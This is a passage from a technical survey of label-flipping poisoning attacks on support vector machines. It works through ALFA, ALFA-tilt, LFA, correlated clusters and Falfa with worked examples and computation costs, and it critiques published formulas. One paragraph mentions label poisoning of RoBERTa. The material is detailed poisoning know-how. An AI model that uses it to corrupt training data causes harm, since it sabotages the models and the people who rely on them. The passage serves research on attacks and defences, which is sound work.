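Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, rank examples by their dual coefficients α as part of FLORAL, a defence that trains an SVM while repeatedly flipping labels against it. Each round, FLORAL takes the B points with the largest α and flips the labels of k of them, chosen at random, where k is much smaller than B. The random choice is meant to keep the procedure from settling into a poor local solution. FLORAL then updates the α's with a single gradient step and ranks the points again.

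The reasoning is that α is an example's weight in the boundary, so an example with a large α is influential. The SVM has already computed these weights, so the attacker doesn't need to estimate influence separately.

However, the ranking produces many ties. Every error vector has α = C, so all of them tie for first, and noisy data may contain far more of them than the attacker can flip. Reserve vectors all tie for last with α = 0. When C is small enough that every α equals C, as in the sorting case for SVMs without an offset, the rule amounts to random selection. The error vectors also include every point that the clean SVM misclassifies, and flipping their labels tends to help the defender.

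In the six-point example, only the points at -1 and 1 have α above 0. With two flips, the largest-alpha rule therefore selects the same points as nearest-first and does no damage.

### What a clean SVM leaves out

An example's α describes its effect with its current label. The clean SVM has no α for the reversed label. That value can be as high as C, even for a reserve vector, and retraining is the only way to find it.

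Furthest-first partly avoids this by using the hinge loss that a point would have after the flip, 1 + m, but that loss is computed under the old boundary. After retraining, the boundary may move to accommodate the flipped point, or it may stay nearly where it was and leave the point misclassified. The error on clean data rises only if the boundary moves. A one-pass score measures how hard a flip pushes on the boundary, but not whether the boundary will move.

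That also depends on the other flips, and a one-pass rule scores each point as if it were the only one.

### Support vectors or confidently classified points?

Biggio and colleagues took the opposite view to FLORAL. They preferred to flip reserve vectors, because a confidently classified point is likely to become a margin or error vector once its label is wrong, and the boundary then has to respond to it. Points that are already support vectors have less far to go. In the version of their attack that Xiao, Biggio and colleagues give, the score is

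α_i/C - 0.1 s_i

plus a random term that makes the flips in the two classes work together. Here s_i is the signed margin divided by the largest margin in the training set, and the attacker flips the lowest scores first. Without the random term, every reserve vector scores below 0 and every error vector at least 0.9, so this order is close to the reverse of FLORAL's.

The evidence for choosing reserve vectors is better, at least for linear SVMs. Furthest-first beat nearest-first in almost all of the 2012 experiments. In the later study, the full attack by Biggio and colleagues also beat both simple rules on most of the real datasets, but it retrains on many candidate sets, so its success can't be credited to the preference for reserve vectors alone. Both simple rules did poorly against RBF SVMs in that study, which supports neither side.

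Bal and colleagues give two arguments for selecting support vectors. The first is that soft-margin SVMs are robust to outliers, which is reasonable for an RBF kernel, where each point's pull is limited, but not for a linear one, where the pull grows with distance. The second is that flips far from the boundary are "easily distinguishable", for which they cite Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012). That paper doesn't support the claim. It uses "easy to be distinguished" to describe the examples the malicious labeller chooses, meaning that their true class is obvious. The paper doesn't test whether a defender could spot the flips, and it found nearest-first the least effective rule.

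They also show that mislabelling the most influential training points damages RoBERTa, a language model, more as the attacker's budget grows. Such flips can therefore do harm, but this doesn't show that they harm an SVM more than flipping reserve vectors does.

In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu give better support for the claim about detection. They argue that a flipped point far from the boundary is surrounded by points with the other label and so looks like an outlier. Their defence relabels a training point to match its k nearest neighbours when a large enough share of them have the same label. They tested it on linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss on 100 examples, against an attack that retrains after every flip. With 20% of the labels flipped, the defence brought the error back to about its clean level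 on two datasets and close to it on the third.

Paudice and colleagues expected the attack's flips to lie far from the boundary, but the defence's success doesn't confirm this. Their main experiment set the required share of neighbours' votes at 0.5. With two classes, the more common label always has at least half the votes, so the defence replaces every label with its neighbours' majority, whatever the point's distance from the boundary. Neighbours near the boundary disagree more often, so the defence should correct flips there less reliably, but the experiments didn't compare flips near the boundary with flips far from it.

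## Trying many candidate flip sets and retraining

An attacker can train an SVM with a complete set of flips applied and measure the damage, which avoids the guesswork of one-pass rules. Several attacks repeat this with different sets of L flips and keep the most harmful set found so far. Retraining accounts for every interaction among the flips in a set, but each candidate set requires training an SVM, so the attacker can test only a tiny share of the possible sets. Biggio and colleagues proposed the first attack of this kind against SVMs in 2011.

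The simplest way to choose candidate flip sets is at random. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues do this for their "random" baseline, drawing ten sets and keeping the most harmful one. Their baseline therefore overstates the harm accidental labelling errors would do, since those errors are equivalent to a single draw.

Drawing more random flip sets increases the highest error found only slowly. If the error caused by random flip sets followed a bell curve, the best of 10 draws would on average lie 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 would lie 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 only 3.2. An attacker does better by proposing sets that are likely to be harmful.

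### Tilting the hyperplane

The 2011 attack does this with a score that combines information from the clean SVM with a random element. The same paper proposes a defence that corrects the kernel matrix. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later revised the attack and named it ALFA-tilt because it tries to rotate the hyperplane, the flat boundary that an SVM draws in its feature space. With an RBF kernel, that space is implicit and the boundary looks curved in the original features. The name is unrelated to "tilted" loss functions, and the defender still trains with the ordinary hinge loss. Despite the similar name, the 2012 attack called ALFA chooses its flips by a different method.

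The attacker trains the clean SVM once. Then, in each trial, the attacker draws a random hyperplane and gives every training example the score

v = α/C - 0.1 s - 0.1 q

Here s is the normalised signed margin from the previous section, and q is the same quantity computed under the random hyperplane. The attacker flips the L examples with the lowest v. Both weights are 0.1, a value from the 2011 paper that gave reasonable results on several datasets.

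Suppose the largest clean margin is 4, and take three examples. A and B are reserve vectors with margins of 3.2 and 3.6, so their values of s are 0.8 and 0.9. C is a margin vector, with a margin of 1, s = 0.25 and α/C = 0.4. This is how they score under two different random hyperplanes:

| Example | α/C | s | q, first draw | v, first draw | q, second draw | v, second draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
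| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | -0.14 | -0.5 | -0.03 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | -0.7 | -0.02 | 0.4 | -0.13 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.285 | -0.2 | 0.395 |

With a budget of one flip, the attacker flips A after the first draw and B after the second. C ranks last both times, even when the random hyperplane strongly favours it.

If q stays between -1 and 1, a reserve vector scores below 0.1 and an error vector at least 0.8. The random hyperplane therefore determines which reserve vectors the attack flips, and almost never causes it to flip an error vector. This narrows the search a great deal, but the attack can't find a harmful set that includes error vectors unless reserve vectors are scarce.

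### How a random hyperplane coordinates the flips

Flips in the two classes often cancel, as the pair at 2 and -2 did in the six-point example. The random hyperplane is meant to prevent this. An example has a high q when its label matches its side of the random hyperplane, so the attacker prefers to flip positive examples on the positive side and negative examples on the negative side. After the flips, the labels of these examples all contradict the random hyperplane, so they all push the SVM towards that hyperplane with its sides swapped.

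In a small example, 100 training points with two features sit at four corners, 25 at each. The points at (1, 1) and (1, -1) have label +1, and those at (-1, 1) and (-1, -1) have label -1. With a linear kernel and C at or below 0.01, every α equals C, so the weight vector w is C times the sum of the points, each multiplied by its label. The clean SVM therefore has w = C × (100, 0). The boundary is perpendicular to w, so the clean boundary is the vertical line between the classes.

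If the random hyperplane is the horizontal line through the centre, with its positive side on top, the examples with high q are the positives at the top right and the negatives at the bottom left. Flipping five of each gives w = C × (80, -20), which rotates the boundary by 14 degrees.

An attacker without this coordination might flip five points at the top right and five at the top left. That is again five from each class, but now w = C × (80, 0), so the weight vector gets shorter and the boundary does not move.

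The printed algorithm generates the random hyperplane by drawing α's and an offset from "a uniform distribution", but it doesn't give the interval. If the α's lie between 0 and 1, the random SVM is a positively weighted vote of correctly labelled points, which usually resembles the clean SVM. In the four-corner example, its weight vector would typically lie within a few degrees of the clean one. As a result, q mostly repeats s, and the trials produce nearly the same candidates. Drawing the α's from an interval centred on 0, such as -1 to 1, gives hyperplanes that point in all directions.

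The normalisation can also go wrong because it divides by the largest q, not by the largest absolute value. If a random hyperplane contradicts nearly every label, the raw values might run from 0.1 down to -4, and dividing by 0.1 gives a range from 1 to -40. The random term can then add as much as 4 to the score, which outweighs α/C, and the attacker starts flipping error vectors. Dividing by the largest absolute value fixes this.

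### Judging candidates by error or by angle

The 2011 version kept the candidate set that gave the highest error on the original labels. ALFA-tilt replaces the error with the angle θ between the clean hyperplane and the tainted one. The attacker computes the cosine of that angle from the two weight vectors:

cos θ = w·w' / (‖w‖ ‖w'‖)

where w belongs to the clean SVM and w' to the tainted one. The attacker doesn't need the weight vectors themselves, because the product w·w' equals Σ_i Σ_j α_i y_i α'_j y'_j K_ij, and the lengths follow in the same way. The formula therefore works for an RBF kernel too.

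Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe ALFA-tilt as maximising this cosine, and their published algorithm keeps the candidate with the largest value. But the cosine is 1 when the hyperplane hasn't rotated and falls as the angle grows, so maximising it selects the candidate that rotates the boundary least. In the four-corner example, the coordinated flips have a cosine of 0.97 and the flips that cancel have a cosine of 1, so an attacker who followed the formula as printed would keep the useless set.

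This is almost certainly a misprint. Demontis and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the 2015 one, describe ALFA-tilt as maximising the angle. They also used it to reach 60% test error in a small example with 60 training points, which would be surprising if the attack minimised the angle. The 2015 experiments are more ambiguous. On one synthetic dataset, ALFA-tilt did more damage to an RBF SVM than any other attack, but slightly less damage to a linear SVM than the best of ten random flip sets.

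*lid svm*, a code repository for a defence against these attacks, directs readers to the website of Biggio's research group for the ALFA attacks. Anyone who uses an implementation should check which way it ranks candidates. A quick test is to include the clean labels, with no flips, as a candidate. Their cosine is exactly 1, so correct code ranks them last, while code that copies the printed formula ranks them first.

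Even in the right direction, the angle is an imperfect measure of test error. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues justify using it by assuming that the data spread uniformly through feature space. If test points lie evenly in all directions around the centre and both boundaries pass through it, the two SVMs disagree on a fraction θ/180 of them, so a 14-degree rotation causes about 8% error. If the test points are at the same four corners as the training points, the rotated boundary still classifies all of them correctly.

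The assumption fits RBF kernels poorly. An RBF kernel is never negative, so the images of any two examples in feature space are at most 90 degrees apart, and the data can't spread in all directions.

The angle also does not measure changes in the offset b, which can cause errors by shifting the boundary without rotating it. The six-point example has only one feature, so the weight vector is a single number. Flipping the label at 2 moves the boundary from 0 to 1 and causes 17% error, but the weight stays positive, so the angle stays at 0.

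Under the uniform assumption, a rotation of 90 degrees gives 50% error, but a rotation of 180 degrees gives an SVM that is always wrong, which is easy to repair by reversing its answers. An attacker who wants a useless SVM should therefore look for a cosine near 0 rather than the largest angle.

Judging candidates by error on the original labels works poorly with narrow RBF kernels. Each training point then has almost no similarity to the others, so the tainted SVM can fit every label it receives, including the flipped ones. When it does, it makes exactly L mistakes on the training set measured against the original labels, whichever L labels the attacker flipped, so all candidates tie even though some may do much more harm on new data. The error count is also coarse on small datasets. With 100 training points it can take only 101 values, while the angle varies continuously. An attacker with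 extra labelled data can avoid the first problem by measuring error on points that the SVM hasn't trained on.

### Greedy selection with a validation set

Paudice and colleagues take this route in their Label Flipping Attack (LFA). The attacker holds a separate validation set and builds up the flips one at a time:

1. For each training example not yet flipped, reverse its label, keep all the earlier flips, and retrain.
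2. Measure the average hinge loss of the retrained classifier on the validation set.
3. Make permanent the flip that gave the highest loss.
4. Repeat until there are L flips.

The six-point example illustrates the search, using the six original labels as the validation set. In the first round, flipping the label of the point at 3 gives a total hinge loss of 0.67, flipping 2 gives 1.5, and flipping 1 gives 2.0 (if the boundary lands in the middle of its tied positions, at 1.5). By symmetry, flipping -1 does as well as flipping 1, so the attacker can pick either. Suppose it picks 1. In the second round, also flipping 2 raises the loss to 4.5, and also flipping 3 raises it to 6. The attacker therefore flips 3, and the SVM predicts the label -1 everywhere, with 50% error. The two rounds take 11 retrainings, while testing every pair would take 15.

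Greedy selection can still go wrong because it never undoes a flip. For example, consider the earlier hardness construction, in which each training example corresponds to a set and each test point to an element, with six test points. Flipping example P makes the SVM misclassify points 1, 2, 3 and 4. Flipping Q affects points 1, 2 and 5, and flipping R affects 3, 4 and 6. With a budget of two flips, an attacker who greedily maximizes the number of errors starts with P and can then add only one more error, for a total of five. Flipping Q and R would have caused six.

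For problems of that kind, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible total. This classical guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a flip never adds more when made later than it would have added earlier. SVMs don't always have this property. In the six-point example, flipping 2 and 3 together did more damage than the sum of the damage from flipping each alone. LFA therefore has no general guarantee, and it may never find two flips that do little separately but are very harmful together.

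In the LFA experiments, Paudice and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hinge loss by stochastic gradient descent (many small corrections, each from a few examples), for 100 passes over the data. This wasn't quite an SVM, because the objective has no ½‖w‖² term and the classifier has no offset. The results are therefore good evidence that greedy flips hurt hinge-loss classifiers, but somewhat weaker evidence about SVMs with a carefully chosen C.

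It is also a little unclear how much their attacker knows. In the description of the attack, the attacker has a validation set from the same distribution as the victim's data. In the experiments, though, the defender tunes the defence on the validation data (100 points per split), and Paudice and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to it. Presumably they mean that the attacker can't tamper with this data, or that the attacker has a separate set. An attacker who chose flips using the same points that the defender tunes on would have an unrealistic advantage.

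Greedy selection takes much less computation when flips don't change the α's. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* uses it for problems with more than two classes, where C is small enough to fix every α. The attacker wants to move a test point from its current class to a target class. Relabelling an example that supports the current class as the target class narrows the gap between the two classes' scores by twice the example's contribution. Relabelling an example from a third class as the target class narrows it by the contribution once. The attacker can compute both effects from the kernel, so each round takes one scan of the dataset and no retraining. The resulting set of flips always works, but it may be larger than necessary.

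### Correlated clusters

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues proposed another search in 2015 that keeps several partial flip sets alive at once. They call the sets clusters, and say that they use the word "correlated" loosely, for flips whose effects reinforce each other. With M starting clusters and N rounds, the printed algorithm goes as follows:

1. Create M clusters, each containing one random flip.
2. For each cluster, try about L random changes. A change reverses one label, and each of the n training labels has a probability L/n of being tried. Train an SVM for each change and record its error on the training examples with their original labels.
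3. Across all the clusters, find the change with the highest recorded error and apply it to make a new cluster.
4. If the new cluster has more than L flips, undo the one whose removal is best for the attacker.
5. Try about L random changes to the new cluster, then delete the worst cluster.

The attacker repeats steps 3 to 5 for N rounds and returns the most harmful set seen at any point.

Unlike LFA, this search can undo an earlier flip. A random change may restore a label that the cluster has already flipped, and step 4 removes a flip whenever a cluster gets too big. In the example with P, Q and R, a cluster of P and Q could grow to all three and then drop P, leaving Q and R, the best pair.

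The population may keep little variety. Larger clusters tend to cause more errors, so the change with the highest error will often belong to the largest cluster, and the deletion step will tend to remove small clusters. Eventually, most of the survivors probably descend from one or two of the starting flips. In that case, the search behaves like greedy selection that samples about L candidates per round instead of all n.

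A random sample of L = 20 candidates has a 64% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of available flips. With L = 100, the chance is over 99%. Sampling therefore loses little for large budgets and more for small ones, but testing every example takes little compute when the budget is small.

Because the search scores clusters by training error against the original labels, it has the same problem with narrow RBF kernels. If the SVM fits every flip, a cluster's recorded error is its size divided by n, so the scores can't guide the search. This evidently didn't happen in the 2015 experiments, where cross-validation chose the kernel width on the real datasets. Correlated clusters did the most damage on several datasets in those experiments but took much more computing time.

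### How many SVMs each attack trains

Retraining takes most of the running time, so the number of SVMs trained is a fair measure of how much computation an attack needs. The counts below exclude the clean SVM, which each of these attacks except LFA also trains once.

ALFA-tilt trains one SVM per trial, and the attacker chooses the number of trials N. N does not depend on the training set size or the budget.

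LFA trains n SVMs in its first round, n - 1 in its second, and so on for L rounds, for a total of nL - L(L - 1)/2. The LFA experiments used 100 training points and 20 flips, which takes 1,810 trainings for each random split, or 18,100 for the ten splits of each dataset.

The correlated clusters algorithm trains about L + 1 SVMs for each of the M starting clusters and each of the N rounds, or roughly (M + N)L in total. It requires N to be at least L, since a cluster can grow by only one flip per round. Step 4 may add another L + 1 trainings each time it runs, if the attacker tests every possible removal. The written description, unlike the printed algorithm, also begins by measuring the effect of each flip on its own, which adds n trainings.

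Xiao, Biggio and colleagues don't report which values of M and N they used. The table uses M = 10 and the smallest allowed N for correlated clusters, and 100 trials for ALFA-tilt. The right-hand column uses 500 examples with 20% of the labels flipped, which is roughly the size of their largest attacks on real data.

| Attack | SVMs trained | n = 100, L = 10 | n = 500, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten random sets | 10 | 10 | 10 |
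| ALFA-tilt | N | 100 | 100 |
| Correlated clusters | about (M + N)L | 200 | 11,000 |
| LFA | nL - L(L - 1)/2 | 955 | 45,050 |
| Every possible set | n choose L | 1.7 × 10^13 | about 10^107 |

At a hundred SVMs per second, the largest LFA run in the table would take under eight minutes, so there is little reason to avoid LFA on datasets of this size. But if the attacker flips a fixed share of the labels, doubling the training set quadruples the number of trainings. Each training of a kernel SVM also usually takes at least four times as long, so the whole attack usually takes at least 16 times as long. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 flips, LFA needs 9.5 million trainings, which would take 110 days at one per second.

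A single LFA run with L = 100 also gives the attacker the flips for every smaller budget, because LFA adds them one at a time. ALFA-tilt and correlated clusters need a new run for each budget. But an attacker with many machines can run all the ALFA-tilt trials at once, while LFA can only train the candidates within a round in parallel, since each round has to wait for the one before it.

The attacker can speed up each retraining in LFA and correlated clusters because each candidate differs by a single label from a training set already used to train an SVM. The solver can start from that SVM's α's and adjust them. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues suggest this "warm start" for a different attack, one that changes labels in small steps, and it should help here too. Flipping a reserve vector is especially convenient because its α is 0. Removing the correctly labelled copy changes nothing, so the solver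 only has to adjust for the copy with the reversed label.

*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) avoids some of the retraining for decision trees, which classify an input by a sequence of yes/no tests. When a flip leaves the tests near the top of the tree unchanged, the attacker keeps them and retrains only the part below. The attacker can also start with the flips estimated to need the least retraining, which may allow the search to stop early. An SVM has no separate branches to confine the effect of a flip, since one changed label can alter the α of any other example through the kernel. The closest equivalent is an SVM with an RBF kernel narrow enough that distant examples barely interact, so most of the α's should stay the same after a flip.

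## ALFA: choosing flips by comparing losses

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert introduced ALFA (Adversarial Label Flip Attack) in 2012. It searches for labels that the tainted SVM fits well and the clean SVM fits badly, rather than for the flips that raise test error the most. With this objective, ALFA trains about ten SVMs whatever the budget, while greedy selection with retraining would train 8,565 to choose 30 flips out of 300.

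### Turning two problems into one

The bilevel problem is awkward because the attacker maximises and the defender minimises. Write g(y', h) for the defender's training objective when an SVM h meets the labels y':

g(y', h) = ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 - y'_i h(x_i))

where w is the weight vector of h. Let f be the clean SVM and f' the tainted one. ALFA looks for the flips that minimise

g(y', f') - g(y', f)

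The first term is the objective the defender reaches by training on the tainted labels. The second is the clean SVM's objective on the same labels. The difference is never above zero, because f' is by definition the best SVM for y'. Its size is the amount by which retraining lowers the objective, and ALFA picks the flips that make this reduction largest.

Since f' is the SVM that minimises g(y', h), the attacker's problem is a minimisation over flips with another minimisation over SVMs inside it. Two nested minimisations are the same as one minimisation over both sets of variables:

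minimise over the flips and h together: g(y', h) - g(y', f)

The clean SVM f never changes, so the attacker trains it once. The attacker could not merge the outer and inner steps this way in the original problem, because the outer step maximises and the inner one minimises.

The reasoning behind the surrogate is that if the tainted SVM fits a flipped label, it must get that example's true label wrong, and it will probably get similar test points wrong too.

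### The surrogate can miss the damage

Neither the test set nor the test error appears anywhere in the new problem. In the six-point example (points at -3, -2, -1, 1, 2 and 3, linear kernel, C = 1), this matters:

| Flipped | Objective if the defender keeps the clean SVM | Objective after retraining | Saving | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 17-33% |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.63 | 0.88 | 17% |
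| 3 | 4.50 | 3.56 | 0.94 | 8% |
| 2 and -2 | 6.50 | 4.72 | 1.78 | 0% |
| 2 and 3 | 7.50 | 2.00 | 5.50 | 50% |

The surrogate ranks the best single flip first, and it ranks the pair 2 and 3 far above the useless pair 2 and -2. But it ranks flipping 3 above flipping 2, even though flipping 2 does twice the damage. The useless pair also reduces the loss more than any single flip does, because retraining on it shrinks the weight from 1 to 1/3, which cuts the loss on the two wrong labels without moving the boundary.

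Xiao, Biggio and colleagues present this surrogate as another way to pose the search for labels that maximise the tainted SVM's loss on the original labels, but the two aren't equivalent. If the boundary after flip 1 lands at 1.5, the loss on the original labels ranks the three single flips 1, 2, 3, the same order as test error, while ALFA's surrogate ranks them 1, 3, 2.

The same gap seems to appear on real data. With a linear kernel, furthest-first needed fewer flips than ALFA to reach 50% error at every training set size on three of the ten datasets in the 2012 experiments. ALFA starts from nearly the same flips as furthest-first, as explained below, and then changes them to improve its surrogate objective, so on those datasets the changes probably made the flips less harmful.

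In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested a variant of ALFA on the Enron spam dataset in which the attacker adds mislabelled copies of test points to the training set. With 3% poisoned data, it raised test error by only 2 points, compared with 15 to 20 for attacks that also control the features. They describe the surrogate correctly in words, but their printed formula has the sign reversed, so it would select points that the clean model fits well and the poisoned model fits badly. If the code followed the formula, the weak result is little evidence about ALFA.

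### The algorithm

The merged problem still has yes/no variables. To handle them, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert include every training example twice, once with its original label and once with the opposite one. The indicator q_i is the weight on the flipped copy of example i, and 1 - q_i is the weight on the original. They then let q_i take any value between 0 and 1.

Each example needs four hinge losses, two under the clean SVM and two under the tainted one:

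- ξ0 and ξ1 are the clean SVM's losses with the original label and with the flipped one. The attacker computes them once.
- ε0 and ε1 are the same two losses under the current tainted SVM, and they change every round.

The problem becomes

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ [(1 - q_i)(ε0_i - ξ0_i) + q_i(ε1_i - ξ1_i)], with Σ q_i ≤ L

and the attack runs like this:

1. Train the clean SVM and compute ξ0 and ξ1 for every example. Set every ε0 and ε1 to zero.
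2. Hold the ε's fixed and find the best q. This is a linear program.
3. Hold q fixed and train an SVM on the doubled dataset, weighting each copy by its share. Compute the new ε's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.
5. Sort the examples by q, largest first, and flip the top L.

The attack needs no test set, and it works with an RBF kernel too, because the ε's depend only on the scores.

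ALFA typically converged in 5 to 10 rounds. Choosing the flips for 300 training examples took about 3 seconds in MATLAB code that Xiao, Xiao and Eckert had not specially optimised.

Step 5 of the 2012 pseudocode keeps flipping labels while the running total of the q's stays within the budget. The linear program already limits the sum of all the q's to the budget, so this loop would flip every label in the training set. The loop should add up the flip costs instead. The 2015 version flips L labels.

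### What the linear program does

With equal flip costs, the linear program needs no solver. Changing example i from unflipped to flipped changes the objective by C times

(ε1_i - ξ1_i) - (ε0_i - ξ0_i) = φ(m'_i) - φ(m_i)

where m and m' are the signed margins under the clean and tainted SVMs, both measured with the original label, and

φ(m) = max(0, 1 + m) - max(0, 1 - m)

is the extra hinge loss an SVM pays for the flipped label compared with the original one. It equals m + 1 when m is above 1, 2m between -1 and 1, and m - 1 below -1. Each example contributes its own term, and the only thing connecting the terms is the budget. So the best choice is to sort the examples by φ(m') - φ(m) and flip the L with the most negative values, skipping any that are positive.

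Since φ rises with the margin, these are roughly the examples whose margins fell furthest. The match is approximate because φ is twice as steep between -1 and 1 as elsewhere. A fall from 5 to 3 gives a difference of -2.0, while a smaller fall from 0.9 to -0.3 gives -2.4 and ranks ahead of it.

The first round is different because the ε's start at zero. No SVM could have these losses, since for any score the losses with the two labels add up to at least 2. The zeros remove the φ(m') term and leave -φ(m), which is most negative for the examples with the largest clean margins. ALFA's first round is therefore furthest-first sorted by signed margin, which avoids wasting flips on points that the clean SVM badly misclassifies.

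The initial zeros are arbitrary, but they give the linear program differences to compare. If the attacker started from the clean SVM's own losses, every difference would be zero and no choice of flips would score better than another.

Here is an example with four points and a budget of one flip:

| Point | m | φ(m) | m' after the first round | φ(m') | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | -1.5 |
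| second | 1.2 | 2.2 | -0.8 | -1.6 | -3.8 |
| third | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| fourth | -0.4 | -0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

In the first round the first point has the largest φ(m), so the attacker flips it and retrains. The tainted SVM still gives the first point a margin of 1.0 on its original label, so the flipped label has a hinge loss of 2. But the boundary has moved far enough to put the second point on the wrong side, so that point's original label now has a loss of 1.8, and a flipped label would have a loss of only 0.2. In the next round the attacker flips the second point instead of the first.

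After the first round, ALFA flips labels to agree with the shifted boundary, and these flips help keep the SVM's boundary there.

The example also shows a flaw in the rounding step. With a budget of three, the linear program would flip only the first and second points, because flipping either of the others makes the surrogate worse. Step 5 still flips the top L points, and the third and fourth tie at q = 0, so which one is flipped depends on the sorting routine. If it is the fourth, the attacker uses a flip on a point that the clean SVM had misclassified. Flipping only the examples with q = 1 avoids this.

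When the points with negative differences do fill the budget, every q is already 0 or 1, apart from ties, so no rounding is needed. If all flips have the same cost, the relaxation doesn't weaken the attack, because for any SVM some best choice of q contains only zeros and ones, and allowing fractions can't lower the minimum. Step 3 is then ordinary SVM training on a set of flipped labels. Any remaining weakness in ALFA comes from the surrogate and the alternation.

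### Why the alternation can stop early

Neither step can raise the surrogate. The linear program finds the best flips for the current SVM, and training finds the best SVM for the current flips, so each does at least as well as keeping the previous choice. This holds only once the first tainted SVM has been trained, because the zero losses at the start don't come from any SVM. In the four-point example, swapping the first point for the second lowers the surrogate by 2.3C before the SVM is retrained. With equal costs there are finitely many sets of flips, so apart from ties the procedure can't cycle and must stop.

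The alternation may not stop at the lowest point. The problem is biconvex, meaning it is convex in each of two blocks of variables but not in both at once. According to *Disciplined Biconvex Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2025), alternating between the blocks never raises the objective, but the point where it settles is only guaranteed to be "partially optimal". At such a point, changing either block alone cannot lower the objective, though changing both together might. The point can be a saddle, and different starting points can lead to different answers.

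The six-point example gets stuck in exactly this way. With a budget of one, the largest clean margin is 3, shared by the points at 3 and -3. Say the attacker flips 3. The tainted SVM is f'(x) = (2x - 1)/3, and the differences are:

| Point | φ(m) | φ(m') | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | 4 | 3.33 | -0.67 |
| -2 | 3 | 2.67 | -0.33 |
| -1 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | -1.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.00 | -1.00 |
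| 3 | 4 | 2.67 | -1.33 |

The points at 1 and 3 tie exactly. If the solver keeps 3, nothing changes and ALFA stops with 8% test error. If it switches to 1, retraining lowers the surrogate further and the test error rises to between 17% and 33%. The exact tie occurs because the dataset is so regular, but ALFA can get stuck in the same way on other datasets. The linear program evaluates the point at 1 using an SVM trained with 3 flipped, so it doesn't account for how the boundary would move if 1 were flipped instead.

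ALFA does worse against a very flexible SVM. If an RBF kernel is so narrow that each flip affects only the flipped example, the first round greatly lowers the flipped examples' margins and barely changes the others. The linear program then selects the same examples again and ALFA stops, so its selection depends only on the first-round ranking. That ranking is nearly meaningless, because with a kernel this narrow and C of 1 or more, almost all the clean margins are close to 1. A defender who uses cross-validation would normally avoid such a kernel.

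One remedy is to run ALFA several times from different starting flips. Each run trains about ten SVMs, so a hundred restarts take about a thousand trainings, still far fewer than one greedy run on 300 examples. The attacker could keep the result with the lowest surrogate value. With spare clean labelled data, it would be better to keep the result with the highest error on that data, which partly accounts for what the surrogate leaves out. The published experiments don't include restarts, so how much they would help is unknown.

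### Unequal flip costs

If flips have different costs and the budget caps their total cost, the linear program becomes a fractional knapsack problem, which maximizes total value within the budget and allows fractions of a flip. The value of a flip is φ(m) - φ(m'), the amount by which it lowers the surrogate. The solution is to take flips in decreasing order of value per unit of cost until the budget runs out, with only a fraction of the last flip if necessary.

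Rounding matters now because the linear program can flip part of a point when flips have different costs. Suppose the first two points of the four-point example, which have values of 1.5 and 3.8 after retraining, cost 0.5 and 2 to flip, and the total budget is 2. The first point has a value of 3 per unit of cost and the second 1.9, so the linear program flips all of the first point and three quarters of the second. In the next training run, the second point appears twice, with a quarter of its weight on the original label and three quarters on the flipped one.

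If ALFA stopped there, the attacker would sort by q and flip the first point, and the second would no longer fit in the budget. This gives a value of 1.5, although flipping only the second point would have used the budget exactly and given 3.8. Knapsack problems with indivisible items are NP-hard, but the attacker can easily compare the rounded set with the single most valuable flip that fits in the budget and take the better one. This always achieves at least half of the best value available for the current SVM.

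Xiao, Xiao and Eckert never ran into this, because every flip in their experiments cost the same.

### Falfa: the same idea with cross-entropy

Neural networks are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which penalises a classifier by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023) adapted ALFA's surrogate to this loss in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data* and called the result Falfa, which works on any classifier trained with cross-entropy.

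The algebra is simpler than for the SVM. Let p be the classifier's probability for class +1, and define the margin m as log(p/(1 - p)) for an example labelled +1 and -log(p/(1 - p)) for one labelled -1. Flipping the label changes the cross-entropy by exactly m. So φ(m) = m, without the SVM's bends at -1 and 1, and the linear program flips the L examples whose margins fell furthest.

The two attacks can therefore rank the same examples differently. For one example of class +1, retraining might lower p from 0.95 to 0.6, so the margin falls by 2.54. For another, p might drop from 0.7 to 0.2, so the margin falls by 2.23. Falfa ranks the first higher, even though the tainted classifier still predicts its original label. If these were SVM margins, ALFA would rank the second higher, with a difference of -4.1 against -3.1 for the first.

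Unlike ALFA, Falfa starts by flipping L random labels and retraining before it solves the linear program. On average it converged in 2 rounds, while ALFA took more than 5. On Falfa's slowest dataset, which had 1,178 training examples, Falfa took 22 seconds and ALFA took 406, though ALFA's times had a standard deviation of 348 seconds. On a dataset with 455 examples, the times were closer, with Falfa taking 5.3 seconds and ALFA 7.4.

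Chang and colleagues attribute part of Falfa's speed-up to its smaller linear program, since ALFA doubles the number of labels and Falfa doesn't. They estimate that this makes each round 5.6 times faster. But with equal costs, both programs can be solved by sorting, which takes a fraction of a millisecond for a thousand examples, so a sensible implementation of ALFA would remove this advantage. Falfa's smaller number of rounds is a real saving, but it could also mean that Falfa settles sooner on a solution close to its random start.

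Its pseudocode also has a sign error. Falfa counts flips without absolute values by multiplying each label change by +1 or -1. The text gives these signs correctly, but the pseudocode swaps them, so every flip would lower the count and the budget would never limit the number of flips.

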